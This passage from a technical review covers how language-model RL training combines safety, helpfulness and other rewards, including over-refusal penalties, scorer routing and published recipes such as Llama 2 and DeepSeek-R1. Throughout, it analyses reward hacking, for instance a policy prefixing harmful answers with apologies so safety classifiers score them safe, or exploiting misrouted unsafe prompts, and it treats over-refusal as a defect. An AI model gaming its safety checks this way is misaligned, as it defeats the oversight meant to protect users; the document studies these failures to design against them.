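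Giving the reasoning and the answer separate advantages solved the problem. Reasoning tokens received an advantage based only on the reasoning reward, and answer tokens received one based only on safety. The policy updated only on responses whose answers differed in safety from others in the group. The reasoning became more harmful, but not uncontrollably so, and the answers stayed safe.

Kim and Kumar tested 1.5-billion-parameter models, averaging the weights of four training runs for each method. They measured how often a model resisted two automated attacks and how often it answered harmless prompts that looked suspicious. They then combined the two rates with a quadratic mean (the square root of the average of their squares). SEAR scored 0.930, against 0.910 for the summed rewards and 0.892 for a reward on the answer alone. The gains are modest, and the quadratic mean slightly favors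 models with unequal rates. For example, rates of 1.0 and 0.8 give 0.906, while two rates of 0.9 give 0.900.

When the researchers inserted harmful reasoning written by another model, SEAR's answers scored 0.901 for safety on one set of prompts, compared with 0.894 for the summed rewards and 0.869 for the answer reward alone. These scores came from the same moderation classifier used in training. Another drawback is that the approach deliberately trains the model to write harmful text, which a developer then has to keep away from users.

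### A penalty for over-refusal and a question to the user

In *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the policy ask what the user means. Their system, SAFE-PRO, works with images and text. In one example, a user uploads a photo of bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner and asks the model to follow the instructions on the labels. Using either product alone is fine, but mixing them releases toxic chlorine gas. The model asks whether the user intends to use both, then helps or warns depending on the reply.

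The reward is

$$R=1.0\,R_{\text{safe}}+0.2\,R_{\text{help}}-0.3\,R_{\text{over}}+0.05\,R_{\text{eff}}$$

where $R_{\text{safe}}$ is 1 if the final answer is safe, $R_{\text{help}}$ rates helpfulness from 0 to 1, $R_{\text{over}}$ is 1 if the model refused a harmless request, and $R_{\text{eff}}$ favors asking fewer questions. Each question reduces the reward by 0.025. Setting helpfulness aside, asking is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe answer by more than 2.5 percentage points. Cai and colleagues chose such a small cost because earlier systems, which rewarded efficiency more, discouraged the model from asking when a mistake would be dangerous.

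In early experiments with nearly equal weights on safety and over-refusal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. Suppose a refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and an answer scores 1. With the final weights, refusing a harmful request gets 0.8 more reward than answering it, and answering a harmless one gets 0.5 more than refusing. Refusing therefore gets more reward on average when the chance that a request is harmful exceeds 38%. With an over-refusal penalty of 1.0, that threshold rises to 60%, so the model would probably comply with many requests that are more likely than not to be harmful.

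This calculation explains the unsafe compliance better than it explains the swings. The large penalties on both errors may have pushed the policy hard in opposite directions as it misjudged different prompts. SAFE-PRO also trains with GRPO, which weakens the effect of the stated weights. Cai and colleagues mention the swings in one sentence and give no figures, so their account is a useful warning but weak evidence for any particular ratio.

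The full system did much better than the researchers' earlier method, which improved the reasoning but never asked questions. With Qwen2.5-VL as the base model, the average safety score rose from 76.2 to 82.8, and over-refusal on a test of harmless requests fell from 38.4% to 19.7%. Both measures improved, as one would expect if asking the user a question resolves uncertainty that would otherwise force the model to guess.

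### When an apology counts as safety

Any of these rewards can go wrong if the safety score responds to the wording of a refusal. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined the data behind two families of safety classifiers. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of these refusals are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety, even if dangerous instructions follow it.

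To test this, Feng and colleagues added a refusal to the start of harmful responses and changed nothing else. The table shows the share of all harmful responses for which at least one of three refusal phrases changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. Three unrelated or neutral sentences served as a control.

| Classifier | Refusal phrases (%) | Control sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7 | 0.7 |
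| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9 | 3.6 |

WildGuard caught 67.4% of the harmful responses before refusal phrases were added, and the phrases made it miss more than half of those. More complete refusals had a larger effect: "I cannot" changed 4.6% of verdicts, while a full apology and refusal changed 37.7%. The two Nemotron classifiers were trained on data based on Aegis2, which includes 5,200 added safe responses that redirect the user, explain a danger or offer other help. The classifiers probably learned from this variety that safe responses don't have to contain an apology.

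Feng and colleagues did not train a policy against these classifiers, but reinforcement learning would probably favor responses that apologize and comply anyway. If an apology at the start of the harmful answer about cleaning products raised its probability of "safe" from 0.10 to 0.90 without making it less helpful, the product of the two scores would rise from 0.095 to 0.86, above the careful answer's 0.79.

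The same shortcut could encourage real refusals. If refusal phrases also raise the safety score of responses to harmless prompts, every refusal gets a small bonus, and z-scoring the safety rewards within each group can scale that bonus up to full size. Feng and colleagues tested only harmful responses, so this effect is still a prediction. Before training, a developer can check for it by adding an apology to a few hundred harmless and harmful answers and rescoring them.

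An alternative to retraining the classifier is to suppress a small set of its internal components. Feng and colleagues found that this reduced the average share of changed verdicts across seven classifiers from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the classifiers recognized genuine refusals almost as well as before.

### What each choice changes

The table compares the effects of these choices. The entries for the refusal shortcut are predictions, and the others combine training results with the behavior each reward encourages.

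| Choice | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal | Usefulness of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harmlessness data | Falls | Rises | Falls as stock replies spread |
| Larger fixed penalty on harm | Falls | Tends to rise, and safe answers become less helpful | No direct incentive |
| Limit on average harm | Falls until the policy meets the limit | Pressure to refuse eases once the policy meets the limit | No direct incentive |
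| Product with credit for redirection | Falls on unclear prompts, about the same on malicious ones | Answers to harmless prompts become slightly more helpful | Rises clearly |
| Separate rewards for reasoning and answer | Combined score with over-refusal improves | Combined score with unsafe compliance improves | No direct incentive |
| Penalty for over-refusal | Can rise if the penalty rivals the weight on safety | Falls | Small incentive through the helpfulness score |
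| Classifier that rewards refusal phrases | Can rise while the safety score improves | Probably rises | Falls, because an apology earns the credit |

Refusals became clearly more useful only when the reward was higher for a good refusal than for a bare one. On harmful prompts, SEAR's reward depends only on whether the answer is safe. In Kim and Kumar's example, the model reasons at length about a blackmail request and then replies with a one-line apology.

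## Training experiments on choosing the scorer by prompt

Choosing the scorer by prompt can avoid some conflicts between scores, because the same weights don't have to suit every kind of prompt. In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of weighting helpfulness at 90% and harmlessness at 10%, which may work well on safe prompts but lead to risky responses on dangerous ones.

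The simplest router is a fixed table that lists the scorers for each category of prompt. The category can come from the prompt's dataset or from a classifier. A learned router needs no categories and predicts which reward model to use for each prompt or batch. Developers can also write separate criteria for every prompt and combine them with criteria that apply to all prompts.

### A table of tasks and scorers

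*The Perfect Blend*, from Meta, divides prompts into five tasks: chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, user engagement, and harmful intent. One reward model scores helpfulness on the first three, and engagement and harmful intent each have their own. Judges then cover the known weaknesses of each reward model. For example, chat has judges for false refusals and factual errors, and mathematics and code have answer checks and unit tests. The reward is

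$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\bar y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ passes every judge for its task}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar y$ is a baseline response to the same prompt. This puts all tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever a prompt's offset. Each task also has its own KL limit and number of responses per prompt. Mathematics and code get looser limits and more responses, because their judges are precise and finding a correct answer takes more exploration.

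The baseline was PPO with a single reward model, which was trained on all the preference data and applied to every prompt. One routed version used a policy gradient, and the other fine-tuned the model on the best response that passed the judges. The table gives results for Llama 3 70B in percent.

| Test | Before | PPO, one reward model | Routed, policy gradient | Routed, best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
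| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 13.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.8 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 |
| MATH | 44 | 46 | 48 | 47 |
| HumanEval (code), no examples in prompt | 15 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 |
| HumanEval, four examples in prompt | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 |
| Safety violations | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| False refusals | 16 | 12 | 4 | 12 |

The largest difference, on code without examples, is better evidence that the judges help than that routing does. When Xu and colleagues removed all the judges but kept the rest of the routed policy-gradient setup, this score also fell sharply after about 180 steps. The PPO baseline had no judges, so the comparison does not show how a fixed mixture with the same judges would have done. The training method matters too, since the two routed versions differ by 17 points on AlpacaEval.

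### Learning which reward model to trust

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, treat the choice of reward model as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one option and sees the result only for that option. For each batch of prompts, the router picks one of four reward models. That model's scores produce preference pairs, and the policy trains on them with DPO. If $c$ is the average embedding of the batch's prompts (a vector that represents their content), the router picks the reward model $k$ with the highest value of

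$$c^\top\hat\theta_k+\alpha\sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1}c},\qquad \hat\theta_k=A_k^{-1}b_k$$

The first term predicts how well model $k$ will do on such prompts, and the second is a bonus for models the router has rarely tried on them. After training on the batch, the router updates only the chosen model:

$$A_k\leftarrow A_k+cc^\top,\qquad b_k\leftarrow b_k-\hat{\mathcal L}\,c$$

where $\hat{\mathcal L}$ is the normalized training loss, so a lower loss counts as a better result. Suppose $c$ is always 1, $\alpha$ is 1, and every model starts with $A=1$ and $b=0$. A model with two results of 0.5 and 0.7 then has a prediction of 1.2/3, or 0.40, and a bonus of 0.58. An untried model has a prediction of 0 and a bonus of 1, so the router tries it next.

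Llama 3 8B averaged 76.3% on three reasoning tests with LASeR. It averaged 74.9% with the reward model that ranked highest on a public leaderboard and 73.7% with an average of all four reward models' scores. Averaging raw scores is a fairly weak baseline. *LASeR* also tested an ensemble that kept the pairs on which the reward models agreed most, which reached 75.4%. *RLAR* (2026), which has a language model choose the reward model for each query, also reports that accuracy fell significantly when it averaged the scores of 50 reward models.

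Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, choose a reward model for each pair of responses instead of each batch. Their router keeps a normal distribution over the weights of each reward model, with mean $\mu_n$ and covariance $\Sigma_n$. For a pair with embedding $h$, it draws weights $w_n$ from each distribution and picks the model with the highest $h^\top w_n$. Uncertain models sometimes draw high values, so the router keeps trying them. It then updates the chosen model with the observed results $\hat r_i$:

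$$\Sigma_n'=\Big(\Sigma_n^{-1}+\tfrac{1}{s^2}\sum_i h_ih_i^\top\Big)^{-1},\qquad \mu_n'=\Sigma_n'\Big(\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n+\tfrac{1}{s^2}\sum_i \hat r_i h_i\Big)$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the noise in the results. The starting means come from a second router, which Wu and Lu trained beforehand on about 50,000 labeled pairs to predict which reward model would pick the better response.

| Labels from | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard (chat) | GSM8K |
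|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed reward model (GRM-Llama3.2-3B) | 61.9 | 64.8 | 74.2 |
| Majority vote of four | 60.8 | 63.4 | 74.2 |
| LASeR | 60.5 | 62.4 | 74.0 |
| Router trained beforehand, no updates | 61.6 | 64.4 | 74.7 |
| Full method | 63.2 | 66.2 | 75.7 |

LASeR did worse than the best fixed reward model here, the opposite of the result in LASeR's own paper. The full method did better, but only by about 1.4 points.

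The advantage of a learned router also shrinks on unfamiliar prompts. On test pairs similar to its training data, the pretrained router chose a reward model that labeled the pair correctly 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best single model. On pairs from RewardBench 2, the figures were 87.9% and 87.7%. A fixed table that used the best reward model for each category would have beaten the router in four of the five RewardBench categories, including safety and mathematics. Such a table relies on already knowing which model did best in each category, but the result suggests that choosing by simple categories can achieve much of the possible improvement.

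Both bandits are vulnerable because low training loss does not mean the labels are correct. If the policy already prefers to comply with unsafe requests, a reward model with the same preference produces labels that are easy to fit, and the router will tend to choose it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address safety when selecting a reward model. A developer can avoid this problem by always applying the safety scorers and leaving them out of the set the router chooses from.

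### Criteria for one prompt and criteria for all

Weng and colleagues write the scoring rules for each prompt before training. One language model writes a weighted rubric, and another turns explicit requirements, such as a word limit, into code. A judge also gives each response an overall rating. With all scores between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$R=\frac{s_{\text{rubric}}+s_{\text{code}}+\alpha\,s_{\text{overall}}}{2+\alpha}$$

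If the prompt has no requirements that code can check, $s_{\text{code}}$ is omitted and the denominator becomes $1+\alpha$. During training, $\alpha$ falls steadily, so the specific criteria carry more weight as the policy improves.

To test the parts, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards and kept the prompts and training budget fixed.

| Reward | IFEval (explicit instructions) | WritingBench |
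|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| One public reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall rating only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall rating | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall rating and code | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The code checks helped most on explicit instructions. The public reward model did almost as well on writing as the full reward, but it slightly lowered the score on IFEval. On IFBench, another test of instruction following, it raised the score from 13.4 to 17.9, while the full reward raised it to 21.3. Routing is meant to address this uneven performance.

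*QUBRIC*, by Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), combines criteria written for each prompt with global criteria such as safety and factual accuracy. The reward is 0.7 times the prompt-specific score plus 0.3 times the global score. Their tests on an Amazon shopping assistant show why both are useful. The table gives average helpfulness and two error rates, in percent.

| Reward | Helpfulness | Duplicate recommendations | Invented product IDs |
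|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks only | 54.8 | 2.8 | 11.3 |
| Prompt-specific criteria | 69.7 | 13.2 | 29.5 |
| Prompt-specific and five global criteria | 68.8 | 1.6 | 7.7 |

When trained on only prompt-specific criteria, the policy partly satisfied them by repeating products and making up identifiers. Adding five global criteria removed most of these errors and reduced helpfulness by less than a point. The exact weighting mattered little as long as the prompt-specific criteria had most of the weight. One measure of helpfulness stayed between 67 and 69 for weights on the global criteria from 0 to 0.3, then fell to 66 at 0.5 and 57 at 1.

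Criteria for a single prompt only work if the prompt is specific enough to grade. When a model narrowed a vague question about safe testosterone levels to a request for a figure from a particular medical guideline, all four sampled responses failed all six criteria, so they would have given GRPO no training signal. Another rewrite, which described an athlete's test results, produced 13 criteria, ten of which separated the responses. Training on rubrics for the original prompts lowered the score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 71.0 to 68.6, while the full method raised it to 76.5.

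### Gates that depend on the prompt

The cleanest test of routing comes from image generation. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) combines three scores: a reward model for human preference, a checklist of requested content, and a checklist of unwanted content. It standardizes each score separately, as in GDPO, but over the whole batch. A language model labels each prompt strict, neutral or open, and the checklist of unwanted content counts only for strict prompts. For example, adding objects is a mistake when the user wants a minimalist image, but adding flowers to an Impressionist country road is a reasonable artistic choice.

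Detectors also check for two tricks the policy had learned: adding garbled text and making illustrations look like photographs. The policy gets no bonus for avoiding these tricks. If a detector relevant to the prompt finds one, the standardized preference score $z$ becomes $z-\max(z,0)$, so a score of 1.5 drops to 0, while a score of −0.5 stays the same.

The researchers trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev with and without each mechanism. For two preference reward models, the table shows the percentage of cases in which a Gemini judge preferred the trained model's images to the original model's.

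| Comparison | Arena reward model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted-content score on all prompts | 60.5 | 52.0 |
| Unwanted-content score on strict prompts only | 64.2 | 58.1 |
| Detectors add to the reward | 52.6 | 41.9 |
| Detectors veto positive preference scores | 63.5 | 57.1 |

Restricting a score to the prompts where it makes sense therefore helped with both reward models, even though the language model and human labelers disagreed in 10.5% of cases on whether a prompt was strict. The veto clearly beat adding the detectors' scores, but it did not beat the runs without detectors, which produced the 64.2% and 58.1%. Each result comes from one training run, and the researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same prompts on which they report results.

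Standardizing over the batch also means the veto has no effect when a prompt's arbitrary offset puts all its images below the batch average. An image that uses a trick can then still rank first in its group.

### When an unsafe prompt reaches the wrong scorer

Routing errors matter more when the safety score is missing. Suppose 95% of unsafe prompts go to a safety scorer, which gives 1 for a refusal and 0 for a harmful answer. The other 5% go to a helpfulness-only scorer, which gives 0.05 for a refusal and 0.95 for a harmful answer.

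If the policy can't tell which prompts the router will get wrong, refusing earns 0.95 on average and complying earns about 0.05, so the errors do little harm. But a router's mistakes usually share some feature, such as a fictional framing or an unusual language. If the policy learns to recognize that feature, complying on those prompts earns it 19 times as much as refusing. Training would then teach it to answer a particular kind of unsafe request, while its average safety score still looked good.

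Applying a safety check to every response, whatever the category of the prompt, limits the damage. How much it helps depends on what happens to a response that fails:

| Safety check on misrouted prompts | Average reward for complying | Reward for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Catches 90%, failures get 0 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| Catches 90%, failures get −1 | −0.805 | 0.05 |

If failures get a reward of zero, complying still gets a higher average reward than refusing unless the check catches about 95% of harmful answers. Changing the reward for failures to −1 lowers that threshold to about 46%. This assumes that the check misses harmful answers at random. If it consistently misses those that open with an apology, the policy can learn to open harmful answers that way.

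In *The Perfect Blend*, a response that fails a judge gets zero reward, and the safety judge is used only for the harmful-intent task. The helpfulness reward model would therefore score responses to an unsafe request in the chat data. The false-refusal judge might even misclassify a justified refusal and set its reward to zero. Some misrouting is likely because part of the chat data comes from real conversations.

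### Shared batches and shared parameters

Separate scorers still affect each other when prompts from different categories share a batch. Suppose half the prompts are mathematics problems, where rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.5, and half are writing tasks, where rubric scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the developer subtracts each prompt's mean and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch (0.355), typical advantages are 1.41 for mathematics and 0.14 for writing. Each mathematics problem then has ten times the influence of a writing task, even if the developer meant to weight them equally.

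Dividing by each group's own standard deviation, as GRPO does, would balance the categories but also magnify small score differences between nearly tied responses. Dividing by a standard deviation computed over each category also balances them and largely avoids this problem.

Weng and colleagues' reward has this imbalance. With $\alpha=1$, failing a prompt's only code check lowers the reward by a third of its maximum, while missing one of ten equally weighted rubric criteria lowers it by at most a twentieth. They also don't divide by the standard deviation, so prompts with code checks can produce much larger updates. This may have contributed to the gain on explicit instructions.

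Routing also can't prevent training on one category from changing behavior in another, because all categories update the same model. Sometimes the change is an improvement. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on instruction-following prompts, scores on tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning rose by an average of 6.3 points. Weng and colleagues trained models without mathematics or science data, and two of them kept or improved their scores on most reasoning tests, with one drop of 0.7 points.

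Interference is more likely when a reward covers only a narrow skill. In one *QUBRIC* baseline, training on automatic format checks alone raised IFEval from 84.0 to 89.4 but lowered the score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 71.0 to 63.8. Training on mathematics without a length penalty made reasoning so long that 66% of responses on the narrative test hit the length limit. With a penalty, the average over the three reasoning tests returned almost to its starting level.

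## What published training recipes disclose

Some developers publish the rules they used to combine scores for a released model. These recipes show that a rule can work at a scale few controlled experiments reach. They rarely show that the rule made the model better, because developers change the data, the base model and the rewards together, and seldom train a second full-sized model with a different rule. The most useful passages are often developers' explanations of why a simpler rule failed.

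### Sparrow and GPT-4

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, describe Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web for evidence. They wrote 23 rules for it, such as a ban on threatening statements. They trained a preference model to score responses as an ordinary reward model does, and a rule model to estimate the probability that the chatbot had followed each rule.

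For training, they added the preference score to the average of the rule scores, along with automatic rewards for validity and conciseness. They first normalized the preference and rule scores, each with its own running mean and standard deviation, because the scores had different ranges. MO-GRPO and GDPO later did something similar within each group of responses.

To choose among several finished responses, they used a product instead:

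$$R_{\text{rerank}}=\sigma(r-\bar r)\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here $r$ is the preference score, $\bar r$ is its average on validation data, and $p_i$ is the probability that the response follows rule $i$. Taking the $n$-th root makes the product lenient, so one broken rule doesn't veto a response. With 23 rules, a response that almost certainly breaks one ($p_i=0.01$) and perfectly follows the other 22 keeps 82% of its score.

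Glaese and colleagues also tested what the rule scores contributed, which is unusual for a recipe. Training on the preference score alone made people like the responses more but increased rule violations. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, as did adding adversarial conversations to the training prompts, and doing both reduced them most. These results are evidence for including a rule score, but they don't show that adding it to the preference score works better than using it as a gate.

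People who tried to make the finished chatbot break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. The chatbot did not improve on several rules, including those on stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect the raters' well-being. They also suspect that the two scores sometimes conflicted, because many raters who supplied preferences had never worked with the rules and may have picked responses that broke them.

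For GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI added classifier rewards only on selected prompts. The classifier was a GPT-4 model that read the prompt, the response and a written rubric, then sorted the response into categories such as a refusal in the desired style or disallowed content. OpenAI rewarded the policy for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing requests known to be safe. OpenAI's later rule-based rewards replaced these categories with narrower yes-or-no statements, combined using fitted weights.

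### Llama 2 switches between two scores

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict and a single model might confuse them. On held-out safety comparisons, the safety model agreed with annotators only slightly more often than the helpfulness model did (64.5% versus 62.8%). On helpfulness comparisons, it agreed with them clearly less often (56.2% versus 63.2%).

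Meta's combination rule uses one of the two scores and ignores the other:

$$R_c(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_s(x,y)&\text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s(x,y)<0.15\\ R_h(x,y)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$\tilde R_c(x,y)=\mathrm{whiten}\big(\mathrm{logit}(R_c(x,y))\big)$$

$R_s$ and $R_h$ are the safety and helpfulness scores after a sigmoid, and the logit reverses that sigmoid. Touvron and colleagues found whitening important for stable training and for balancing the reward against the KL penalty.

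The tag can matter more than the threshold. The table applies the rule to the cleaning-products example, using the classifier's probability of "safe" in place of Meta's safety score. It omits whitening, which does not change the order.

| Response | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward on an untagged prompt | Reward on a tagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful answer | 0.90 | 0.881 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
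| B: harmful answer | 0.10 | 0.953 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| C: refusal | 0.99 | 0.047 | −3.00 | 4.60 |
| D: vague answer | 0.95 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 2.94 |

The refusal has the lowest reward without the tag, below the harmful answer, and the highest reward with it. Meta's safety model may favor refusals less than this classifier does, because a tenth of the safety model's training data came from helpfulness comparisons. Touvron and colleagues added these comparisons partly because they helped the model choose between two safe responses. Still, the safety model's 56.2% accuracy on helpfulness suggests that a policy learns little about usefulness from tagged prompts.

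At a threshold of 0.15, the filter had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's safety test set, so 45% of unsafe responses scored above the threshold. These misses don't affect tagged prompts, where the safety score always applies, but on an untagged prompt a missed response gets its helpfulness score instead. If the harmful answer's safety score rose from 0.10 to 0.20, its reward would jump from −2.20 to 3.00, the highest of the four.

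A false alarm lowers a good answer's reward, which for the careful answer would drop from 2.00 to below −1.73, the logit of 0.15. The filter's precision was 0.89, so only 11% of the responses it flagged in the test set were safe, but that set contained many unsafe responses. About 44% of responses in Meta's safety comparisons as a whole were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the filter flagged about 5% of safe responses. If only 1% of responses to untagged prompts were unsafe and both error rates stayed the same, more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms. The real share of false alarms is probably lower, because safe answers to ordinary questions are less likely to be borderline, but precision measured on risky prompts is still a poor guide to precision on ordinary ones.

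A low threshold was a reasonable choice because it limits false alarms on ordinary prompts. It also leaves most of the protection to the tags, so accurate tagging is critical.

### DeepSeek-R1 keeps reward models away from reasoning

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for mathematics, code and logic. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that such models are prone to reward hacking in long training runs and that retraining them takes a lot of compute. R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, was trained on the equally weighted sum of two automatic rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags.

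R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a third reward for the final model, equal to the share of words in the target language. In tests, this reward slightly reduced the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the text easier to read.

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which may explain part of that downside. Suppose all 16 responses to a problem are correct, 15 are entirely in the target language and one is 98% in it. That one gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as a single wrong answer among 15 correct ones would get. Leaving out the division would help, but a gate on correctness would not, because every answer is correct.

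For general prompts, DeepSeek trained two reward models in different ways. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1. It also made sure that winning and losing responses had similar lengths overall, so that the reward model would not learn to prefer longer answers.

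The safety model was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response individually labeled safe or unsafe. Such labels can give the score a meaningful zero point, as with the cost model in Safe RLHF.

The two models also score different parts of the response. The helpfulness model scores only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to judge its usefulness to the user while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model scores the reasoning as well, since harmful content can appear there even if the summary is a refusal. This may discourage the kind of reasoning that Kim and Kumar rewarded to help a policy recognize harmless requests.

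Each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, and only the corresponding model scores it. The full rule is

$$R=\begin{cases}r_{\text{accuracy}}+r_{\text{format}}+r_{\text{language}}&\text{for reasoning prompts}\\ r_{\text{helpful}}+r_{\text{format}}+r_{\text{language}}&\text{for helpfulness prompts}\\ r_{\text{safe}}+r_{\text{format}}+r_{\text{language}}&\text{for safety prompts}\end{cases}$$

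Helpfulness and safety scores are therefore never weighed against each other within a group, and their scales don't have to match. But the rule has no equivalent of Llama 2's threshold, so an unsafe response to a prompt in the helpfulness dataset would receive no penalty for being unsafe.

DeepSeek also limited how long the policy trained on the learned rewards. The last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and general prompts with preference rewards entered only in the final 400. More steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. Limiting the steps thus partly serves the same purpose as a weight or a KL penalty, since the policy has less opportunity to find the reward model's loopholes. However, it also gives the policy less time to learn what the reward model gets right.

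### Microsoft AI puts rewards in order of priority

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a current training recipe in detail. The model has a trillion parameters, with 35 billion active at a time. Microsoft AI first trained three specialists, one each for science and mathematics, agentic coding and tool use, and helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness and safety specialist learned from a reward model, several AI judges and automatic checks.

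Microsoft AI gives two reasons for not simply adding these scores. First, their scales differ and their spread changes from prompt to prompt. Second, some requirements, such as safety, are non-negotiable.

In an audit of training responses, 87.8% of those that broke Microsoft's content policy still got a reward-model score of at least 3, where the top quality score is 5. Even a graded safety rating correlated only weakly (0.29) with the yes-or-no policy verdict. The audit gives no matching figure for responses that followed the policy, so it doesn't show whether the reward model penalizes violations a little or not at all. Either way, a weighted average could leave many violating responses with a positive reward.

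The safety reward therefore uses a gate. One judge decides whether a response complies with the policy, and a response that fails gets the minimum reward whatever its other scores. A response that passes gets a weighted mixture of the reward model's score and the judges' scores. This is the same kind of floor as in the cleaning-products example, with the same risk if the judge is wrong.

Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes unsafe compliance and needless refusal as defects within one reward, with the scores combined according to the severity of the potential harm. Needless refusal does not trigger the gate, though. Microsoft AI labels each prompt with the expected behavior, which is to refuse, partly refuse or answer. A second judge checks how far a response engages with the request and penalizes both needless refusals and compliance with severe requests. A third checks the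 tone, for example whether the response moralizes.

The gate determines which responses are acceptable, but the scale problem still applies to those that pass, because the mixture is still a weighted sum. Microsoft AI avoids this on some other prompts with a lexicographic rule. For instruction following, the main reward measures whether the response meets the user's explicit constraints, and the reward model's quality score counts only if all responses in the group score the same on those constraints.

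Suppose three of four responses meet every constraint and one fails. Each of the three gets a GRPO advantage of +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73, regardless of how well they are written. If all four meet every constraint, quality alone determines the advantages. This method works whatever the scale of either score. Unlike strict priority over single responses, it doesn't need a single number to represent the whole ordering.

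The rule can also reward a well-written response that ignores the user's instructions, because quality determines the advantages when all four responses fail equally. Microsoft AI's gates on other prompts avoid this by requiring a minimum score before the quality score applies.

Ties can also be rare, especially in large groups. If each response independently has a 95% chance of a perfect score, all the responses get perfect scores 44% of the time in a group of 16 and about 0.1% of the time in a group of 128. Microsoft AI averages several judgments per criterion to reduce noise, but small differences between the averages can break ties. Unless the rule counts near-ties as ties, the policy may rarely learn from the quality score.

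Two other rewards in the recipe deal with trade-offs that a plain weight handles badly, and one of them controls length. AI judges tended to make responses longer, so Microsoft AI worked out a normal range of lengths for each type of prompt and penalized only responses outside it. A policy therefore cannot keep increasing its reward by making responses shorter, as it could with the brevity rewards that ruined accuracy in *Multi-Reward Hacking*.

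The other reward depends on both correctness and confidence. A confident correct answer earns the most, a hesitant correct one earns less, declining to answer is neutral, and a confident error gets the largest penalty. If, for example, a confident correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a confident error earns −2, answering confidently has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. The ratio of reward to penalty therefore determines how sure the model should be before it answers confidently.

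Microsoft AI found that simple judges scoring writing style as 0, 1 or 2 worked better and were harder to exploit than judges using finer scales or criteria written for each prompt. This conflicts with the gains from prompt-specific criteria in *QUBRIC* and in Weng and colleagues' experiments. General criteria may suit style better than content. However, Microsoft AI gives no figures for the comparison, so its finding is weaker evidence than those experiments.

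### Merging specialists instead of scores

A developer that trains separate specialists can give each one a reward suited to its task, but merging them is then the difficult part. Microsoft AI had its three specialists generate responses, filtered them and trained one model to imitate those that remained. Helpfulness and safety supplied 33% of the examples but only 2% of the tokens, while science and coding supplied 56% of the examples and 89% of the tokens. Microsoft AI found it important to balance the number of examples rather than tokens. A short round of reinforcement learning then improved safety and style and reduced over-refusal. It included some science and coding problems because reasoning slowly got worse without them.

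*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. Since R1, DeepSeek has also stopped using reward models that return a single number for tasks without an automatic check. The policy itself now judges answers to these tasks using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answers together. DeepSeek reports that this needs few human annotations and gives robust scores.

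A policy that judges its own outputs may overlook its own faults, and in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, self-judging left one model worse than before training. DeepSeek also trains the policy's ability to judge, which may prevent this, but its model is far larger, so its success does not show whether that training made the difference. Microsoft AI built a strong model with a conventional reward model, so neither recipe shows that its approach is necessary.

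To merge the specialists, DeepSeek replaced its earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes a response, and the specialists, called teachers, show how likely they would have been to write each token. Training minimizes

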